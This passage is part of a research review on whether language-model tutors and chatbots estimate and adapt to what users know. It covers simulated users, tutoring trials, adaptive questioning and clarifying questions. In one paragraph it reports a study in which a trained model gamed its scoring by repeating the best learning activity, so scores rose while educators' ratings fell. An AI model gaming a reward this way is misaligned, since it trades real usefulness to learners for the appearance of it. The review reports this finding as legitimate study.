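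Lee and colleagues conclude that no single model serves all users equally well. This may be because each model has a fairly fixed style that suits some users better than others. A model that adapted well would score well at every level. But each figure is based on 60 conversations, so many of the differences in the table are too small to interpret.

No model scores above 0.13 for delivery on a scale that runs to 1, which is more striking than the ranking. To find out why, the researchers classified all 214,642 concepts that the models explained. For novices, 37% of the explanations came before the user had the prerequisites, another 28% failed because the whole reply was too much to take in, and only 11% moved the user forward. For advanced users, 89% were redundant because the user already knew the concept well, and 3% moved the user forward. For intermediate users, 68% were redundant.

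Advanced users start out knowing 80% of the concepts well, so a model that picked concepts at random would explain something familiar about 80% of the time at first, and more often as the user learned. Against that baseline, the 89% redundancy figure looks like the result of a model taking no account of what the user knows. It isn't clear how much better a model could do, though, because an answer often has to restate familiar ideas to connect them. Lee and colleagues give no scores for a human tutor.

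Other figures partly reflect how the simulation works. Advanced users start at about the level that ends the conversation, so they have almost no room for gains (0.3 to 0.7 steps). Their overload scores, from 0.87 to 0.91, are nearly as high as those of novices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts easily absorb dense replies. The models also ran with their reasoning turned off. In Zhang's role-playing test, high reasoning effort nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 5.5's use of facts that its character couldn't know, so reasoning might improve these scores too.

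### How far to trust the simulated users

Lee and colleagues checked the simulation against the real conversations by comparing pairs of strategies or models wherever the human difference was more than negligible. If real novices felt less overloaded by the Socratic strategy than by the comprehensive one, for example, simulated novices should too. The simulated difference went in the same direction as the human one in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 for professional questions (74%), compared with the half expected from guessing.

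Agreement was much higher for novices, at 13 out of 13 in mathematics and 10 out of 12 in the professional fields. For intermediates in mathematics, it was no better than chance. The finding that models overreach with novices is therefore better supported than the findings about more knowledgeable users. The overall figures are also less certain than their significance tests suggest (p = 0.003 for each field), because the tests treat several ratings of the same conversations as independent evidence.

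It is also unclear how much the elaborate model of knowledge contributes. The researchers compared it with three simpler simulations, in which a model plays a user of a given level. The best of these starts from a profile and an initial knowledge state but never updates that state. It follows a design by Dou, Galley and colleagues, whose *SimulatorArena* provides 909 annotated conversations for checking simulated users against real ones. On the overall rating, the only measure all the simulations share, this simpler version agreed with people in 16 of 22 comparisons (73%), and the full version did so in 17 (77%).

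Simulated users also engaged with more of the concepts in the mathematics conversations, 71% to 78% compared with 48% to 56% for real users, who skipped things they did not care about. The update rules, like the four labels, cannot represent a specific wrong belief.

All of these checks concern group averages. The researchers choose the simulation's starting state, whereas a chatbot has to work out each person's state. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that estimating an individual's starting state from their behavior in an open-ended conversation "remains challenging".

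They also suggest using the simulation to train models, which would make its simplifications matter more. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, show how this can go wrong. They asked a model to plan five learning activities for each of 2,000 described learners, and scored each choice by how well it suited the description. They then trained an open-weight model to correct the weakest plans. The average score for those plans rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the ratings given by 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

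The trained model had learned to repeat the best choice in all five activities. This scored well because the score was calculated as if the learner had gained nothing from earlier activities. The measures in *KNOWSIM* would penalise this repetition, since an explanation becomes redundant once the user knows the concept. A model trained on them might exploit other loopholes, such as never reviewing anything because simulated users never forget.

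### Whether a mistake changes the reply

A more direct test of adaptation is to change the evidence about a student and see whether the reply changes. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) used 75 situations recorded while children practised equations in tutoring software with a parent's help. Each prompt listed the student's correct and incorrect steps, the hints shown, the skills involved and the recommended next step. Three models from 2024 suggested what the parent could say. Borchers and Shou then removed one type of information at a time and measured how much the meaning of the suggestions changed.

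Leaving information out of the prompt significantly changed the suggestions in only one of the fifteen combinations of model and missing information, when Llama3-70B wasn't given the student's errors (p = 0.035). Borchers and Shou conclude that even the best model barely approached the adaptivity of conventional tutoring software.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. Suggestions made with and without the list of errors counted as different only if they differed more than randomly paired suggestions typically did, and most of those random pairs came from different situations. A model could address a mistake in one version, ignore it in the other, and still be counted as unchanged. The rest of the prompt also often contained the same information. Without the list of errors, the model could still work out where the student was stuck from the hints and the recommended next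 step.

In one example, a child solving 2x + 1 = 5x + 10 asked about dividing both sides by 2 or 5, which doesn't help at that point. Llama3-8B suggested asking about the child's plan so far, a question that would suit almost any student. GPT-4o suggested asking why the child thought of dividing, which at least responds to what the child said. Yet Llama3-8B scored highest for responding to errors on an automatic measure of teaching quality, with 68% against 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama3-70B. The margins of error are wide, between 11 and 14 points, but the example shows how a reply can count as good teaching without using anything specific to the student.

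Few studies both estimate what a person knows and check what effect using that estimate has. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies of tutoring with language models published up to August 2026. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, but only 20 included an explicit estimate of the student's knowledge, goals or feelings. In 14 of the 20, the tutor used the estimate to choose what to do next. Nine of those 14 also had a defined teaching strategy and reported some later result. Ten of the 88 studies measured what people learned, and only one tested whether they retained it or could apply it to something new.

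When researchers build an estimate of what a student knows into a tutor, the tutor usually uses it. Few of the studies show whether a different estimate would have changed the tutor's reply, or whether the changed reply would have been better. A tutor that adapts to a student's level also may not stay at that level. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan in which Spanish tutors told to write at a given level of proficiency drifted away from it over long conversations.

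*AdaTutor* (2026) provides some evidence that choosing a response to fit the student can help. The training method generates feedback in several teaching styles at the same point in a session, compares the results, and teaches the tutor to pick the better style based on the student's work and the conversation so far. After five turns, this tutor did significantly better than the strongest alternative on three sets of problems. GPT-4.1 mini also tutored better when it followed this tutor's choices of style than when it kept to one style. But the students in these comparisons were simulated, and simulated students may respond to a hint much more readily than real ones.

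### Tutors in real use

The evidence from real students is better for adapting the choice of exercises than for adapting explanations. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial by Chung and colleagues in which a tutor chose the difficulty of the next exercise based on how the student was doing. These students did better in an unaided final exam than students who had followed a fixed sequence. The result shows that a running estimate of a student can be useful, but a tutor can choose a harder exercise with only a rough idea of how well the student is coping, without knowing which concept they lack.

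*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts its style of explanation. The system extracts features such as the student's apparent understanding from the conversation and uses them to choose between sets of teaching instructions. In simulations it scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 and 0.64 for two fixed sets. In a live comparison of 656 conversations with 359 high-school students, it shortened the longer conversations by about three turns without lowering teaching quality, but the researchers found no significant gain in learning. The shorter conversations might mean that students understood sooner or that they gave up.

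The tutor in *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026) comes closer to what the lymphoma patient needs, because it tries to identify the particular error. Students wrote short essays about their strategy for a problem. A model predicted the type of error in each essay, gave feedback on it, and made a new prediction after each revision. About 80% of students ended with an essay that the model classified as correct. Since the same model diagnosed the errors and judged whether they were fixed, the figure may partly measure how well students learned to write essays it would classify as correct.

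Ordinary chatbots rarely give students a chance to show what they know. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, analysed 14,637 replies from GPT-4o mini to 203 students on a university course in AI. The model had no teaching instructions. It gave a complete solution in 55% of replies and an explanation in another 40%, and asked the student to reason or try something in only 2%. When a model gives the solution, it has little evidence of whether the student could have found it. The researchers did not test whether stronger and weaker students got different replies.

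Instructing a tutor to teach does not solve this if students hardly talk to it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor instructed to coach students instead of giving answers. Students assigned to use it alongside Khan Academy exercises rose 1.3 percentile points per term in the national mathematics rankings, a small effect of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. Khan Academy practice without AI has produced similar gains. Nearly all the students assigned to Khanmigo tried it at least once, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

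In a companion experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026) got more encouraging results by building the tutor into exercises that required three correct answers in a row. The gains on a later test were still only marginally significant, and they were mostly on material that students had practised.

The messages the Tennessee students did send were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A bare answer, like the student's 27 batches of spice mix, can still point to a specific mistake, but a click on a suggested prompt contains none of the student's own words.

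## Finding out by asking questions

If a chatbot can't tell from a patient's message whether they understand "transformed", it can ask. It can have the patient rate their own understanding, or test it with a question such as "What is different about a lymphoma after it has transformed?" Every question takes the patient's time, so the chatbot needs a way to choose the few worth asking.

### Choosing a question

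Test designers often choose questions with item response theory, which places people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance that someone answers correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

and the information that the answer gives about their ability is $p(1-p)$.

If a question is at the person's level, $p$ is 0.5 and the information is 0.25, the highest possible. If it is two units too easy, the person has an 88% chance of getting it right, and the information is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10. A correct answer then changes the ability estimate little, because the examiner already expected it. The standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so reducing it to half a unit takes 16 questions at the person's level, or about 38 that are two units too easy.

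An adaptive test estimates a person's level as they answer questions. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the steps, though its test-takers are language models. The test starts with a random question, estimates ability from all the answers so far, picks the unused question that is most informative at that estimate, and repeats until the estimate's standard error is small enough.

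Sixteen questions are too many to ask before explaining something, and the answers would give only a single ability score. Two patients with the same score could lack different concepts, and this formula treats all wrong answers alike.

Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, choose questions in a way that can pick out particular gaps. They look for the question $x$ whose answer $y$ should most reduce the uncertainty $H$ about how the person would answer a whole set of other questions $Z$:

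$$\text{expected gain}(x) = H(Z \mid \text{answers so far}) - \mathbb{E}_y\bigl[H(Z \mid \text{answers so far},\ x,\ y)\bigr]$$

Wang and colleagues use a language model trained on earlier students' answers to choose questions for a new student. The model simulates how the student might answer each candidate question and how each answer would change its other predictions. In their example, a student can't work out how to share 3.9 litres of juice among 13 friends, which takes both division and decimals. A fixed test continues with similar problems, while their method selects questions about whole-number division and small sums of money, and the answers show that the trouble is with decimals. They report that the method predicted students' other answers better than simpler ways of choosing questions did.

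The method needs records from many earlier students, which nobody has for most subjects. Writing the questions is less of an obstacle once someone suspects a particular misconception. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) found that models can reliably write diagnostic programming questions when given a misconception's definition.

### Teaching a student with a hidden misconception

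*Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) tested whether a model can identify a student's misconception while teaching. One simulated student multiplies 1/5 by 2/5 and gets 2/5 by applying the rule for adding fractions. Another correctly gets 2/25, but adds 1/2 and 2/4 to get 2/6. Each example the teacher picks is also a question, because the student guesses the answer before the teacher reveals it.

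The language model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Its prompt described the possible types of student and instructed it to work out which type it was teaching. The main comparison was with ATOM, a program with an explicit model of each type. ATOM finds the type that best explains the student's guesses so far, then picks the example most likely to lead that type of student to the right rule.

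With simulated students, GPT-4 taught faster than a program that picked examples at random, but more slowly than ATOM or a program that guessed the student's type at the start and never revised the guess. At the end of each session, the researchers asked GPT-4 which type of student it had taught. It was right 100% of the time for English past tenses, which had four types of student. For fractions and mathematical functions, which had two types each, it was right 67% and 53% of the time. Its accuracy for functions had been higher, at 64%, after ten examples. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 gave too much weight to recent exchanges. By then, most students had learned the rule and no longer made revealing mistakes, but their early mistakes were still in the conversation.

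Ross and Andreas also had people learn a hidden numerical rule after giving them a hint that was right about one part of the rule and wrong about another. ATOM correctly identified which part each person had wrong in 71% of cases and GPT-4 in 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. People still learned about equally fast from both, and faster than from random examples. GPT-4 apparently taught people well in general, perhaps because it tended to start with small numbers, which are easy to work with. Its success as a teacher is therefore not evidence that it had identified what each person had wrong.

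Newer models do better at a related task. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models a map of points worth different rewards and the route a learner had taken through it. The learner knew only some of the connections between points, and the model could reveal one more. A teacher could point to the highest rewards, or work out from the route which connection the learner was missing. Most models' choices, including GPT-4o's, best fitted the second strategy, and most models scored close to the best possible teacher. Some people used the first strategy and did worse.

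The models' teaching did not reliably improve when they first had to list three connections that the learner probably didn't know, even though the connections they listed were sensible and this step helps people. The learner was a program that always took the best route it knew of, so any detour pointed to a gap in its knowledge. Real students also take detours for many other reasons.

Other researchers have tried training. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) describes MISTAKE, a framework that generates examples of faulty reasoning and has improved models' ability to infer misconceptions. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a teacher model on simulated students. The model has to infer each student's type from the student's replies, and it receives a reward when the student improves.

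### Credit without a test

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Ask Good Questions for Large Language Models*, use a version of item response theory to keep a running estimate of a user's ability on each concept in a subject, in this case ways of getting more oil out of a reservoir. Their system's questions are suggestions for what the user could ask next, not a way to find out what the user knows.

After each chatbot reply, a language model lists the concepts the reply covered. The system then adds an imaginary correct answer for each concept to the user's record and recalculates their ability. As in the false-belief stories, hearing something counts as knowing it, so a patient who still thought "transformed" meant "spread" would get credit for the concept.

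The system prefers source texts whose difficulty is one unit away from the user's ability. By the formula above, the user has a 27% chance of success on a text that is one unit harder and a 73% chance on one that is one unit easier, and the system treats the two as equally suitable. After 20 rounds, its estimate of the user's ability on the main concept had risen from 1.44 to 4.85, a gain of 3.4 units, compared with 2.3 for each of two simpler methods. But the estimates include the imaginary correct answers, so they can't show that anyone learned anything. Wu and Lu also report 100% accuracy on test questions after 20 rounds, but a language model answered those questions from the transcript, so the score shows that the conversation covered the material.

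The suggestions themselves may be useful, since ten reviewers rated them more varied and more relevant than those of the simpler methods. The weakness in the estimate also looks easy to fix. Wu and Lu had already built a bank of more than 3,100 multiple-choice questions, and the system could ask the user one of those instead of making up an answer.

### How often models ask

Unless prompted, models rarely check what the other person means or understands. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared messages from human teachers, supporters and persuaders with those GPT-3.5 wrote in their place at the same points in the conversations. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see". The gap depended on the type of question, though. In English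 lessons, the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers did (in 11.6% of messages, compared with 12.0%) but far fewer clarifying ones.

Training partly explains why chatbots ask fewer questions than people do. Developers train chatbots on pairs of replies to prefer the better one, and in one widely used set of such pairs, the preferred replies contained questions less often (13.8%) than the rejected ones (18.4%). The more of this training an open-weight model received, the less its use of questions and acknowledgements matched that of people. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more raised its follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations from 11% to 42% of messages, well above the 28% for people, and it often asked where a person would not have.

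*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in logs from real chatbots, users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. People who played the assistant in another dataset also clarified in only 2% of turns, so a low rate isn't necessarily a fault. The chatbots differed more clearly from the human assistants in how often they said more than the user had reasonably asked for, which happened in 45% of the chatbots' turns and 5% of the humans'. A chatbot can cover several possible needs at once instead of asking, but this gives a novice more to take in.

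The same researchers selected 1,740 real requests and tested whether models asked a question when they should. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly refrained from asking 96% of the time when no question was necessary, but asked only about 2% of the time when one was. The 2% figure exaggerates the problem because a program decided which requests needed a question by predicting what the user would do next, and its predictions were only moderately accurate. For example, it labeled "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though a chatbot can reasonably answer that straight away.

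The newest comparison, *DigitalCoach* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), recorded 72 sessions of human coaches helping people learn software such as Excel and Blender, then had six models write the coach's lines. GPT-5.4 gave instructions, confirmations and explanations, but never asked a question to find out what the learner was thinking. Gemini 3 Flash then coached ten people live.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | People | Model |
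|---|---|---|---|
| English lessons, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Emotional support, GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% |
| Software coaching, Gemini 3 Flash | Requests for information | 7% | 2% |

Learners' scores on a matching task rose by 55 percentage points with human coaches and by 32 with Gemini. Across both groups, people whose coach spent more of the session diagnosing problems learned more (a correlation of 0.69). Human coaches had other advantages, such as being able to draw on the learner's screen, so the correlation doesn't show that diagnosis caused the difference.

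To ask at the right moment, a model must also recognise when it is unsure. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to work out which image a speaker was describing. The models were confident nearly all the time, and even a finer measure of one model's uncertainty did not match when it asked for clarification.

### When a question pays

In the invented lymphoma example, asking a question helps the chatbot decide whether to explain LDH. A correct answer about LDH raised the chance that the person knew the concept from 47% to 80%, and a wrong one would lower it to 10%. Suppose that explaining LDH to someone who knows it is as bad as not explaining it to someone who doesn't. If the chatbot doesn't ask, its best choice is to explain, which is wrong 47% of the time. If it asks first and explains only after a wrong answer, it makes the wrong choice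 15% of the time.

Now suppose that leaving out a necessary explanation is five times as bad as giving an unnecessary one. Even after a correct answer, there is a 20% chance that the person was guessing, so explaining is still the safer choice. The chatbot would explain LDH whatever the person said, so asking would waste time. Giving a short definition is often less trouble than asking a question. Asking makes more sense when the answer would change the whole reply, as it would for the doctor and the patient who ask the same question.

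People may also find questions annoying, and Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that answering them can make people more likely to accept faulty replies. In their study, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant's help. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. Two of the three replies each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within one week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% for the others.

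Some of that difference probably comes from better replies. The questions let the assistant match people's preferences, while people who weren't asked any received random options and had more reason to ask for changes. People pointed out the mistake in 30% of faulty replies when the assistant had asked questions and 38% when it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. If questions do make people less careful, the effect could matter more for explanations, because a patient can check a delivery date far more easily than a claim about lymphoma.

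A question also wastes time if the model ignores the answer. *DICE* (2026) describes a tutor that asked three more guiding questions after a simulated student had already solved the problem, and another case in which a tutor replied "That's correct!" to a wrong answer. Having plenty of answers doesn't guarantee a good inference either. The prompted models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested had plenty and still failed to beat a constant guess.

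Training can make questions more efficient. In a human study, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared a model before and after training it to clarify vague requests. The trained version produced results closer to the target, asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and processed about half as much text per round.

### Taking people's word for it

People rate their knowledge of single terms more reliably than their overall level, so asking "Do you know what LDH is?" is a reasonable way to decide whether to define it. "How much do you know about this?" is the quickest question, but the answers are less reliable.

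People's general statements about themselves can be misleading in other areas too. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 143 of the 180 participants said they often or always double-check an AI's details and weigh up the alternatives. Yet even those who had not answered any questions pointed out the planted mistake in only 38% of the faulty replies, though some of them may have checked and missed it.

People's remarks about their own progress can also mislead a model. In the live coaching sessions, Gemini relied on learners to report their progress, and one learner had to say "I'm done" before it would move on. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes followed a learner's mistaken remark even when the screen showed something else.

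Self-reports are least useful for detecting wrong beliefs, because people who hold them think they are right. A patient who believes that "transformed" means "spread" can honestly say that they know the word. To discover the mistake, a chatbot has to ask a question that the patient would answer differently if they understood the word correctly. Multiplying 1/5 by 2/5 was this kind of question for Ross and Andreas's students.
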